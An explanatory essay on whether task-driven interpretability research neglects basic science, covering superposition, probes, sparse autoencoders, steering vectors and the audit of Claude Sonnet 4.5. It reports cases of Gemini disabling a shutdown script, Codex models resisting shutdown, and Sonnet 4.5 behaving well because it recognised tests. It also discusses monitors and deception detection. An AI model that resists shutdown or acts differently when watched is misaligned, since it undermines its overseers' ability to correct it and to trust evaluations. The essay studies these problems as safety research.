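# Does task-driven interpretability starve the basic science that future tools will need?

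## Background: how interpretability works and what changed in 2025

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers design the training procedure, but they do not write the rules the network ends up following. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough, and nobody can tell how the network arrives at an answer just by looking at those numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work this out by recording and altering what the trained network computes. Many do so for AI safety, because a model's answers may look the same whether it passed a test by learning the right thing, finding a shortcut or recognising the test.

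Since 2025, more interpretability researchers have judged their work by its results on concrete tasks, especially by whether a method beats simpler ones. Critics fear that this takes effort away from more basic questions, such as what units a network computes with and how it organises the computation. They think future safety tools will need the answers.

### Three features in two numbers

When a network processes an input, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called its activations, and passes the list on. In a large language model, the list has thousands of entries. If a layer had only two, each list could be plotted as a point on a flat sheet of paper.

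A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. Suppose this network represents three features: whether a text is in French, whether it is computer code, and whether it is verse. Each feature has an arrow on the sheet, and the arrows are equally long and 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for French, (−0.5, 0.87) for code and (−0.5, −0.87) for verse. If a text has a feature, the network adds that feature's arrow to the activation. To read a feature back, one multiplies the activation by the feature's arrow, entry by entry, adds the two products, and replaces a negative sum with zero.

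| Text | Activation | French reading | Code reading | Verse reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French prose | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| English code | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| English verse | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Code with French comments | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Code with a French poem in the comments | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when only one feature is present at a time. When two are present, they interfere, and each reads at half its strength. When three are present, they cancel out, and the activation is the same as for a text with none of the properties. So the scheme is worth using only if the features rarely occur together.

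Superposition means storing more features than a layer has dimensions. The example is a simplified version of an experiment by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022). In *Toy Models of Superposition*, they trained very small networks to squeeze a list of artificial features through a narrower layer and then recover it. Their network computes x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x is the list of features, the columns of W are the arrows, ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and b is an offset that helps filter out small amounts of noise. For the three arrows above, WᵀW has ones on its diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else, and the −0.5s are the interference.

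The network had two dimensions in which to store five features of unequal importance. It stored only the two most important when the features were often present, but began to store the others as well once the features became rare. A version without the ReLU step never did this, however rare the features were. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still classify superposition in large language models as a hypothesis in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

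If the hypothesis is right, it explains why the obvious way to take a network apart, neuron by neuron, has long frustrated researchers. In the example, this means looking at one of the two numbers at a time, but the first number goes up for French and down for both code and verse. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes how researchers who studied single neurons kept finding "polysemantic" ones, which respond to several unrelated things.

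The example also assumes that each feature has an arrow. This is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that features correspond to directions in the space of activations, and that an activation is a sum of those directions, each weighted by how strongly its feature is present. "Linear" refers only to this sum. Whether a text is French, for example, is a complicated function of its letters. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version of the hypothesis, which covers some of the concepts a network uses, but counterexamples to the strong version, which covers all of them.

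The word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and declined to commit to any. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. Such a structure could be a curve or a surface as well as a single direction.

### The tools

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property. To build one for French, a researcher collects texts, labels each as French or not, records the activations and fits a rule that separates the two groups, often a single direction. Probes take little work to build and little compute to run. But the researcher must already know what to look for, and a successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, which the network may not use.

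A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change what the model does. One simple way to find one is to run the model on two contrasting prompts and take the difference between the activations. In the toy network, adding (1, 0) would push the model towards treating any text as French.

Both tools start from a concept that a person has chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to find the arrows without anyone first specifying what they stand for. It is a small additional network that turns each activation h into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds h as a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary D that it learns during training. In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term is the reconstruction error, the second penalises large or numerous nonzero entries in z,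 and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If training succeeded on the toy network's activations, the dictionary would contain the three arrows. For a real model it can contain millions of directions, and someone (these days usually another language model) has to look at the texts that activate each entry most strongly and propose a name for it.

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers claim carries out a particular computation. The claim specifies which components take part and what passes between them. One well-known circuit is a pair of attention heads, components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Together they let a language model detect a repeated phrase and continue it as before. Researchers test a claimed circuit by switching off or altering a component and checking whether the behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

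A baseline is a method that is simpler or takes fewer resources than a new one and is used for comparison. An SAE's ability to detect French means little until researchers know how well a probe does on the same texts, or how well the model does when a user simply asks it to name the language.

### From reverse engineering to proxy tasks

People have looked inside neural networks since the 1980s, but the programme that shaped today's field began around 2017, when Chris Olah and colleagues published pictures of what the parts of image-recognition networks respond to. By 2020 this had grown into a project called "Circuits", which treated a network as a set of understandable features joined by understandable algorithms. The aim was to reverse engineer the network, a process Sharkey and colleagues break into three steps: take the network apart, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and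 test the hypothesis. This worked on small cases. Researchers discovered, for instance, that one small network had learned to do modular addition (sums that wrap round, as on a clock face) using a method, based on Fourier transforms, that its makers understood only in retrospect.

Language models were harder to interpret because so few of their neurons stood for one thing. In the informal essay *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described what he hoped for if researchers could undo superposition. Well-understood features and circuits would serve as a foundation, much like axioms in mathematics or machine instructions in software. Few people work at that level, but anyone can use it to check a claim. Olah argued that without this foundation, researchers easily find whatever they look for, even if the network hasn't computed it. For example, a probe will detect a dog's head in a layer where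 the network has so far detected only a snout, fur and eyes. He imagined using the foundation to map related features, explain how abilities appear during training and, most ambitiously, check claims about everything a model might do, such as that it will never lie. He called all this "extremely speculative and uncertain". He also expected such a young field to learn more from researchers who follow their own taste than from people who reason backwards from safety goals.

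Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) looked like the way to understand what happens inside language models. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic used one to extract readable features from a single-layer language model, and by mid-2024 the field was applying the method to models with billions of parameters. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and learned little from the first months. The team could lower the reconstruction error, but nobody could say what a given error meant for understanding the model. The team learned more from concrete tasks. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, team leader Nanda (2025) says that SAEs were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but did worse than probes and steering vectors when the researchers already knew which concept they were looking for. The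 team cut back its work on SAEs in early 2025.

By July, when the podcast host Rob Wiblin interviewed him, Nanda had moved away from his earlier hope that the field would fully reverse-engineer AI models. The team made the change official in December 2025, acknowledging that in a strictly technical sense it was giving up on complete reverse engineering. It did not ask others to stop, but it wanted reverse engineering to be one bet among several. It urged more researchers to ground their projects in proxy tasks and to set a time limit on open-ended exploration. A proxy task is a measurable task on today's models whose solution should indicate progress on a goal that nobody can test yet.

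Some researchers still defend the older ambition. Barez and colleagues describe an "ambitious" school, with the researcher Leo Gao as its main advocate, which holds that partial understanding cannot rule out hidden failures in the next generation of systems.

### Basic, task-driven and applied work

Basic interpretability research looks for general facts about how neural networks represent information and compute, whether or not those facts have an immediate use. For example, "Toy Models of Superposition" studied how small networks fit five artificial features into two dimensions, a task with no practical use of its own.

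Task-driven interpretability, which its advocates call pragmatic interpretability, is work that people choose or judge by results on proxy tasks. In one example, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, then had other teams try to uncover it without being told what it was. The particular goal did not matter. Success was meant to suggest that the same methods could expose an unplanned goal in a future model, though the strength of that evidence is open to doubt. Google DeepMind admires the exercise but points out that the teams had access to documents that included some of the incriminating training texts, so some solutions came down to a clever search.

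Some descriptions of the approach are narrower than others. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's entry *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) associates it with lightweight tools such as steering and probing. Google DeepMind's version allows any method, even a very complicated one that came out of reverse engineering, provided it outperforms the alternatives on a task that matters. This difference is very important for basic research, because the narrow description leaves out most of what basic researchers might hope to contribute.

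Applied work aims to meet a present-day need, such as catching misuse of a product already on the market. A monitor that does this at a tolerable cost is a success. A task-driven researcher who got the same results with the same monitor would still have to ask whether those results are evidence about future systems. For this reason, Nanda and his team reject the label "applied" for their work.

A single project can fall under more than one of these headings. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested it for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour contrary to its developers' intentions, and measured a rate of zero. But the model had become good at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. A small team under Jack Lindsey took the difference in activations between a prompt about being tested and a prompt about talking to a real user, and subtracted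 it while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of roughly 8 per cent. This was applied work because it served the audit of a product. Google DeepMind also presents it as a good example of task-driven work, because Sonnet 4.5 was one of the best available stand-ins for more capable models that will also recognise tests. The project began as curiosity about what would happen if the model were steered towards thinking it was in real use.

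Basic research can also be task-driven, because "basic" describes a project's purpose and "task-driven" describes how people choose or grade it. For projects that aim at understanding, Google DeepMind accepts any falsifiable prediction as a proxy task, as long as the subject is relevant to the larger goal. For example, one claim about representation is that a single direction governs whether a model refuses harmful requests. Researchers can test it by deleting that direction and checking whether the model complies with such requests. Basic research can't be task-driven when researchers have no task yet on which to test an answer, or when the time limit runs out before they find one.

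## The worry broken into claims that can be checked

The worry about task-driven interpretability is largely a reaction to one post, in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its change of direction. The team's rules are less strict than some critics think, but a few of them do put pressure on basic research.

### What the team asks of a project

A project starts from a "North Star", the team's name for a long-range goal that would help the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in every area) go well. The researcher then picks a proxy task that tracks progress toward that goal. For example, if the aim is to catch an AI that is scheming against its developers, one North Star would be the ability to detect deception in future systems. A proxy task would be to detect lies that today's models tell without being trained to, such as when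 a user asks a model whether it faked some tests.

A proxy task is good enough if success on it would convince the researcher that the North Star was closer. A lie detector that only flags a model writing "I should lie now" would do well on some benchmarks, but it would miss any model that lies strategically. For some goals, such as detecting deception in future models that reason in vectors instead of words, the team can't think of a decent proxy task. In such cases it usually advises waiting until more capable models make the problem easier to study.

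A researcher working on a task tries the simplest methods first: prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probing. The team did this when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was due to shut it down. From the model's reasoning, the researchers guessed that it had found no way to both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. They told it in the prompt that the shutdown took precedence, and it complied every time. They stopped there, without looking at the model's activations. The team wants researchers to develop new methods only when the standard ones have failed on a task, and then to compare the new methods against the standard ones.

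Researchers may also start from curiosity. They choose a setting that resembles future systems in some important way, explore it freely for a fixed time, and then look for a task to confirm what they found. The team aims for two weeks of exploration and recommends pausing every few days to ask whether the work is making progress. Anyone who has no task by the end may extend the time once, again by a fixed amount.

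The task can come after the discovery. In one project that the team supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a model trained to reason step by step with the base model it came from. They measured, roughly word by word, how much the two models' predictions differed. Large differences were rare, and most fell at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and backtracked to recheck its work. When the researchers supplied the "Wait" themselves, the base model continued fairly well. So perhaps it could already backtrack and only failed to do so at the right times. To test this, they had the base model write and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a good part of the reasoning model's performance. Building this hybrid was the proxy task, which the researchers found only at the end of the project.

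Basic researchers will find other rules harder to accept. The team does not want findings confirmed purely in interpretability's own terms. It gives less weight to showing that an SAE feature has causal effects and seems to represent "this is a test" than to showing that a vector made from test-related prompts changes how often a model resorts to blackmail.

The team also wants an especially convincing North Star and proxy task from projects that study toy models, very small language models such as GPT-2 Small, or "model organisms", which researchers have deliberately trained to have some worrying trait. It thinks that researchers exploring such models can too easily end up studying quirks that will not carry over to advanced systems. The experiment that squeezed five features into two dimensions would have had to meet this standard. A commenter under the post argued for the opposite policy,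 on the grounds that future systems will be expensive to evaluate, aware of their situation and perhaps scheming, and that an artificial model with those traits may be a better stand-in than a real one without them. One of the post's authors agreed for work that tests a single, narrow phenomenon researchers already expect, but not for exploratory work.

The team wants people to judge ambitious reverse engineering, like other work, by how much it helps on tasks, and not by how closely an SAE reconstructs a model's activations. It expects this position to be controversial.

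The demand to beat baselines applies in full only to projects whose contribution is a method. A project whose contribution is understanding can rest on a confirmed prediction instead, so Venhoff and Arcuschin had little need to show that their way of comparing two models was better than other ways. But the team believes that most insights into models very different from future systems are not directly useful. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, whom the team also supervised, found features that indicate whether a model knows facts about the person or thing in a question. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer or claim not to know one. The team values this work mainly as evidence that SAEs are good at turning up surprises, and less for what it revealed about how models hallucinate. Someone doing basic research might well value the findings about hallucination more.

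### What the team concedes

The team agrees that some fraction of the field should ideally do basic science, though its members disagree about how much priority it should get. One objection to their approach is that undirected research has heavier tails, meaning that a few unpredictable discoveries may be worth more than everything else put together. The team responds, "We think this might be true!" They still think the next researcher to choose a project should lean towards task-driven work, partly because they believe curiosity-driven work is over-supplied. They would find foundational research more reasonable for someone who expects dangerous AI to look nothing like today's language models, and they name superposition as a subject that has stayed relevant across several kinds of network.

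The time limit is also looser in an appendix, where the team invites readers to treat it as a check-in after two weeks. Researchers can continue if they still have ideas or see signs of progress, try another approach to the same problem for two more weeks, or allow longer where experiments are slow. Nanda describes the limit similarly in his talk. This is hard to reconcile with the rule of a single extension, so a supervisor could cite the post to support either a strict limit or a lenient one.

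Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the steering work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help before that. One project he supervised, led by Christina Lu, began with the question "What is the Assistant?", where the Assistant is the character that a chatbot plays. The group spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. Eventually it found that the main direction of variation in its data seemed to measure how Assistant-like the model was being. The group could then test whether holding that direction at a high value makes a model harder to trick into breaking its rules. Google DeepMind accepts that the project might have failed if the group had looked for a task at the start. It thinks Lindsey can work with looser rules because his team gets early access to new models and has unusually good judgement, and it doubts that many readers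 are in that position. This is a single success, and nobody has reported how many similar searches failed.

### Four claims

The fear that this approach will starve basic science combines four claims:

1. Judging work by wins over baselines moves effort away from basic questions.
2. Task-driven work does not answer those questions along the way.
3. Robust future tools need the answers.
4. The answers take too long to obtain once the need for them is plain.

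The worry is justified only if all four claims are true. If effort does not move away from basic science, there is no shortage. If task-driven projects produce the answers as by-products, nothing is lost when effort moves. If future tools work well without the answers, the loss harms science but not safety. And if researchers can get the answers quickly when a tool requires them, they can safely put the questions off until then.

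The worry is less probable than any of its four claims because it requires all of them to be true. If each claim has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the whole worry has a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. With three claims at 90 per cent and one at 30, the result is about 22 per cent. Even that probability could justify spending on basic research if the harm would be great enough.

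**Are researchers moving away from basic questions?** Google DeepMind's announcement shows that one influential team wants researchers to change what they do, which is weak evidence that they have. Counts of the people, papers and grants devoted to basic questions before and after 2025 would be better evidence, provided they account for the field's growth. If interpretability grew from 100 researchers to 300 while its basic researchers grew from 40 to 60, their share would fall from 40% to 20% even though their number rose by half. A real decline could also have another cause, such as disappointment with SAEs. The most persuasive evidence for the claim would be specific cases, such as a promising basic project that a supervisor ended after two weeks, or a good paper that reviewers rejected because it beat no baseline. Steady growth in basic work would count against the claim, as would signs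 that the work people left was not answering basic questions anyway. Google DeepMind's unproductive months of lowering reconstruction error may be an example of such work.

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh describes how the shift could happen without anyone intending it. Interpretability work can be judged by how well it helps people understand a model or by how much it improves a chosen metric. The metric is easier to read, so people come to rely on it when deciding which projects continue. Work on a model's internals also takes more resources than prompting, yet people compare the two on results alone. The projects that survive are the ones that beat the baseline, whether or not anyone learned anything from them.

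As an example, yogesh cites natural language autoencoders, a method Anthropic published in May 2026 in which a model learns to describe activations in ordinary words. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can tell which part of an activation produced a given description, and that the description may include things the activation does not contain. This is a fair complaint about the tool, but it does not show that anyone dropped a basic project to build it. The written rules also exempt projects aimed at understanding from the contest that yogesh objects to. Finding out whether reviewers and managers respect that exemption requires checking the record.

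**Does task-driven work answer basic questions anyway?** A fair test would start from a fixed list of basic questions, such as what a feature is, and trace where the evidence on each one came from. If much of it came from task-driven projects, that would weaken the claim that such projects leave basic questions unanswered. A series of useful tools that nobody could explain would support the claim.

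The team's own examples produced some basic science but left basic questions open. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that was present in all of its training data, without changing the data. After several failures, they succeeded by removing, during training, the parts of the activations that corresponded to unwanted concepts. The method would have been unlikely to work if those concepts had no definite place in activation space, so its success modestly supports the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, even though they had set out to solve a practical problem. The hybrid of a base model and a reasoning model also yielded a fairly general idea about what reasoning training teaches, but didn't show how either model represents the need to backtrack.

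The shutdown case is less encouraging. Once a line in the prompt had solved the problem, the team had no reason to continue. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist shutdown even with that line. Google DeepMind can only guess why, because it has no access to those models' internals.

**Do future tools need the answers?** A robust tool keeps working on models that are more capable, differently built or trying to evade it. Basic findings can help. The essay *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* mentions that the discovery of induction heads, the pairs of attention heads that continue a repeated phrase, led to better state space models, a rival to the design behind most chatbots. The claim that tools *need* such findings is much stronger. It would gain support if simple tools began to fail on new models and only a better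 account of features or circuits could repair them. It would lose support if probes and steering vectors kept working through several generations of models while nobody understood them any better.

Some people think we will need guarantees. A commenter on *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* imagines that ambitious interpretability could make us certain an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs, and sees no equivalent in the pragmatic approach. Leo Gao makes a related case for full understanding. Such guarantees are only a hope for now, and how much they matter depends on whether a tool that usually works would be enough.

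The Sonnet 4.5 audit shows how hard it is to judge this from a success. The steering vector worked although its makers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. Yet several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without bringing back the misbehaviour. Google DeepMind also raises the possibility, which it thinks unlikely here, that such a vector contains concepts related to misbehaviour as well as to testing. Subtracting the vector might then cause the misbehaviour that the subtraction is supposed to reveal. The most direct way to find out would be to learn what else the vector represents, which is a basic science question.

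**Would the answers come too late?** This is more likely if basic questions have stayed open despite years of serious effort, or if each step of the research had to wait for the one before. It is less likely if researchers have answered such questions quickly once a new need arose, or if AI systems could take over much of the research.

Theorists had discussed models' awareness of being tested for years, but researchers had hardly seen it before 2025. By the end of that year, Anthropic had a partial remedy. Lindsey's team got there quickly with an existing tool, steering vectors, so its speed doesn't show how quickly researchers could find out how a network represents something. The team's advice to wait before studying deception in models that reason in vectors is a bet that the answers will not take too long. The team has good reason to wait, since nobody knows what those models will look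 like, but the answers could come too late.

### Ngo and Shah

In the comments under Google DeepMind's post, Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, objected to choosing research by its expected impact, by comparative advantage and by whether it will pay off within ten years. He expects this to steer people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity, and he cited Newton and Darwin. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), a reply to the post, also appeals to history, with a story about Venetian glassmakers. Rohin Shah, whom the team credits with having been right about many of its points long before it was, answered Ngo that the "vast, vast majority of progress in the world" comes from what Ngo had called marginalist approaches, so anyone who thinks they can succeed should lean towards them.

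Ngo then dropped the word "marginalist" because it covered two kinds of work he was sceptical of for different reasons. One was work that pays off mainly in politics, such as demonstrations meant to alarm governments. The other was engineering-type work on making models safer. He wanted more science-type work, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and, if it succeeds, lets people know in advance that a system will be safe. He put ambitious interpretability in this category. He saw pragmatic interpretability as engineering that could drift into politics. For example, a way to stop models acting differently when tested might help to fix them, or it might only supply better evidence for persuading politicians and company leaders. Shah repeated his point in the new terms and added that "engineering" in Ngo's sense includes a great deal of what most people call science.

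Shah does not dispute Ngo's opening complaint that effort is moving away from basic questions, but he disputes that safety depends on answering them. He thinks that monitoring a model's written reasoning, limiting the damage a misaligned model could do, and interpreting reasoning models could each decide whether a catastrophe happens, though perhaps no one could tell beforehand. Their disagreement is therefore about whether robust future tools need answers to the basic questions.

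Even on this point, Shah and Ngo disagree less than it first seemed. Shah had taken Ngo to mean that everyone dies unless researchers understand intelligence from first principles. Ngo denied this. He thinks engineering-type work may well reduce the risk, but that it relies on luck and can easily do harm, whereas principled work is more reliably good. Shah granted that any part of AI safety, including the scientific part, has at least a 10 per cent chance of making things worse, but he still expects engineering-type work to reduce the risk substantially overall. Shah thinks a tool that will probably work is well worth building, while Ngo does not want to have to rely on one. Evidence about how long simple tools last is relevant to their dispute, but it would not settle how much certainty is enough.

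Ngo (2026) has since made a different case for basic research in *What just happened?*, an essay on the history of AI safety. He argues that people can invent a story about the impact of almost any project, because the future could go in so many ways, and that money and prestige then influence which story they believe. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers concerned about safety developed it at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Ngo thinks it helped make ChatGPT a success and so sped up the AI race that worried them, though Paul Christiano, one of those researchers, denies that it mattered much to ChatGPT. Ngo would rather honest people aim at deep scientific understanding.

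This argument is about how reliable impact estimates are, so it would hold even if no future tool needed a basic result. It therefore doesn't support the fear that future tools will be worse. Its main example is also a technique with obvious commercial value, which most interpretability work lacks. And a proxy task gives some protection against wishful stories about impact, because the researcher can fail at it.

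## Tracing today's tools back to the research they came from

Researchers can check whether today's tools needed answers to basic questions, but they can't yet check whether future tools will. The method is to take a tool that works, list the findings it relied on, and ask whether the discoverers of each finding had a use in mind and whether someone could have built the tool without it. Project Hindsight and TRACES, two American studies of the 1960s, did this for other sciences.

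Google DeepMind opens its case for task-driven work with the steering vector from the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In his talk, Nanda went further and called ambitious reverse engineering basically useless in this instance.

### What Anthropic did

According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, two observations led the researchers to study test recognition. As training went on, the model's outputs increasingly included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. The researchers had also trained an SAE on activations from the model's middle layer and used it to compare an early version of the model with the final one. On scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, several features related to fake or fictional content were among the ten that grew most between the two versions.

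The model rarely misbehaved when it wrote that it was being tested. It might also have been recognising tests without mentioning it, in which case its good results would mean little. To find out, the researchers collected 14 directions that might represent this recognition. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

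For each pair, the researchers computed the vector v = h₊ − h₋, the difference between the activations at the two prompts' last tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). As the model worked through a test, they replaced its activation h at every position with h − cv, where c sets the strength of the change. They tuned c by trial and error, since too small a value has no effect and too large a value makes the model write nonsense. They threw out garbled transcripts.

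The main test had 100 artificial scenarios. In one, the model finds that a compliance scan is about to expose its own misconduct and that it could delete the evidence unobserved. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, and more than 80 per cent of the time it said it was being tested. All 14 vectors made it say this less often. Most of them made it misbehave in 5 per cent of scenarios or fewer, including several that caused no misbehaviour, and the highest rate was 8 to 9 per cent. Steering with ten randomly chosen SAE features caused no misbehaviour, so it is unlikely that any strong enough steering would have had the same effect.

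Google DeepMind's figures of 0 and roughly 8 per cent match Anthropic's, but they describe only one set of scenarios. Those scenarios closely resembled some that Anthropic used in training. The 8 per cent is also the worst result from 14 attempts, and picking the worst of several noisy results tends to overstate the effect. Steering raised the count from zero to one or a few on 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and left it at zero on a test about financial crimes. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the 100 main scenarios, more than Sonnet 4.5 did under any of the vectors.

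Google DeepMind also claims that the best vector came from a single pair of prompts and that SAEs did not beat it. This is harder to confirm, because Anthropic does not name the vector behind the 8 to 9 per cent in its discussion of the results. The comparison was also uneven. The researchers scaled all the SAE vectors to the same length but let the lengths of the prompt-pair vectors vary, and a longer vector steers the model more strongly. In a separate experiment, an AI auditor held long conversations with the model, and the "fictional scenario" prompt-pair vector and the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content stood out for making several kinds of behaviour worse.

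The prompt pairs did about as well as SAE features and took far less work to make. That is enough to support Google DeepMind's practical point, because the field had put great effort into SAEs partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions. Calling the SAE "useless" would still be too strong, since it helped draw attention to the problem and supplied ten of the vectors, as well as the random ones used as a check. The researchers might have managed without it, though, because they could see the growing number of remarks about tests by reading what the model wrote.

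### Where the steering vector came from

The main steps run from 2013 to 2023. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes most of them in its history of its own method.

| Year | Step | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Arithmetic on word vectors | Better representations of words for language software |
| 2016 | A "smile" direction in image generators | Controlling the images |
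| 2016 | Linear probes | Understanding the layers of a network and finding faults |
| 2020 | Changing activations with the help of a classifier | Controlling generated text |
| 2022 | Searching for a vector that produces a chosen sentence | Controlling generated text |
| 2023 | Subtracting activations on one pair of prompts | Controlling text and drawing out hidden abilities |

Word vectors are lists of numbers that a program such as word2vec learns for each word from a large body of text. Researchers found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a result close to the vector for "queen". The difference between two words' vectors could therefore represent a relation that also applied to other words. Three years later, others found that shifting an image generator's activations in a certain direction made the faces it generated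 smile.

Probes came from a different kind of question. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, wanted to know what the layers of an image-recognition network contribute, given that no layer can add information about the picture that was not in the layer before. They illustrate the answer with a photograph of a lion, shown once as a picture and once as a page of computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the picture. A network's layers likewise turn information into a form that is easier to use.

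They fitted a separate probe to each layer to measure this, and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the probes' error rate fell almost steadily from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent at the last layer they measured. The steady decline surprised them, since training requires categories to be easily separable only at the end of the network. Even this work had a practical side, because they also wanted to use probes to debug bad models.

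The methods of 2020 and 2022 brought steering to language models but were laborious. Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues needed a separate classifier for each quality they wanted in the text, and Nishant Subramani and colleagues had to run an optimisation for every new vector. Turner and colleagues avoided this work by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered one with a declaration of love. At the best layer, a vector for weddings made GPT-2-XL, a small language model, mention weddings more than 90 per cent of the time, up from about 2 per cent. The effect was smaller on harder tests. In one model, steering cut a standard toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 and made the text somewhat less fluent.

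Anthropic's prompt-pair vectors follow nearly the same recipe, which is just a subtraction and an addition. The calculation uses none of the earlier work, but that work gave researchers a reason to try it. Without some evidence that concepts correspond to directions (the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis), nobody would expect the difference between two prompts to mean anything when added to a third.

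No single step was essential to that expectation, because the evidence turned up separately in word vectors, image generators and image classifiers. Steering didn't depend on Turner's project either, because Kenneth Li and colleagues independently developed a similar method in the same year. They used linear probes to find the parts of a model that respond differently to true and false statements, then steered those parts towards truth. But both groups could draw on the earlier evidence, so the coincidence doesn't show that steering would have appeared without that evidence.

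The recipe draws much less on the reverse-engineering programme, and uses no circuits, SAEs or theory of superposition. Turner and colleagues do borrow the idea of the "residual stream" from a 2021 paper on circuits. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output, and seeing it that way makes it natural to add a vector of one's own. Still, Dathathri's group was already changing activations in 2020, before that paper came out.

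Defenders of basic research can rightly point out that the tool relies on a general fact about neural networks, and that some of the best early evidence for this fact came from two people who mainly wanted to understand what layers do. That was in 2016, when nobody was trying to stop a chatbot from recognising tests. Defenders of task-driven work can reply, also rightly, that the fact fits in one sentence and that people trying to control or improve something made most of the steps in the table. The history is a good reason to take simple, general facts seriously, including those that applied work turns up by accident, but it is weak evidence that useful tools have to wait for a full account of features or circuits.

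### What the vector left unexplained

Building the vector took little theory. Explaining its effect would take more, and Anthropic suggests that methods for finding circuits might help. The SAE features explain little of the model's unsteered behavior. The researchers took 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model and looked at those that did not mention a test. Four of the features were only slightly better than chance at predicting which of these responses would be misaligned.

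The gap became more important when Anthropic repeated the experiment on its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5. Hua reports in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that steering again made the model talk less about tests but had little effect on misalignment. Anthropic had stopped training on scenarios that resembled its tests, and Hua tentatively guesses that the new model relied less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave. A commenter under his post suggested that steering can suppress a model's remarks about tests while its recognition of them still influences it. The result is good news about the model if Hua is right, but the audit may have missed misalignment if the commenter is.

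Hua and his colleagues had trained the models they studied to act differently in tests, so they knew what the hidden behaviour was, and steering brought it out. This shows that the method can work, but not that it worked on Opus 4.5. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models, although this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

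### Probes as monitors

Google now runs probes in public versions of Gemini to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks. The alternative, having a second language model read every request, can double the cost. A probe avoids most of that cost by using activations that Gemini already computes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that their best probes were about as accurate as a language model prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They got better results by letting the probe decide the clear cases and passing the remaining 8 per cent to the language model, though the margins of error were wide.

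Kramár and colleagues credit Alain and Bengio with the first linear probes, but most of their own work was engineering. A simple probe gives every token a score and takes the average, which fails on long prompts. Suppose ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt form a request for help with an attack and score 5 each, while the rest score −1. The average is −0.94, so the probe doesn't flag the prompt. The new probes use the highest-scoring tokens, or the highest-scoring stretch of ten, and would give this prompt a 5. Similar ideas already existed in text classification. For some of the designs, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes programs and improves them by trial and error.

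None of this required knowing what a feature is. Engineers might even have arrived at the probe without Alain and Bengio, who mention that by 2014 others were already reusing the late layers of image networks for new tasks. A low-compute monitor for a language model is a fairly short step from there. Alain and Bengio added a way to measure how usable the information is at each layer, and Gemini's probes do read from a middle layer.

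### Analysis that improved models

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University defends interpretability with a longer list of successes. The oldest is from 2013, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to see what an image network was responding to and used it to find a better network.

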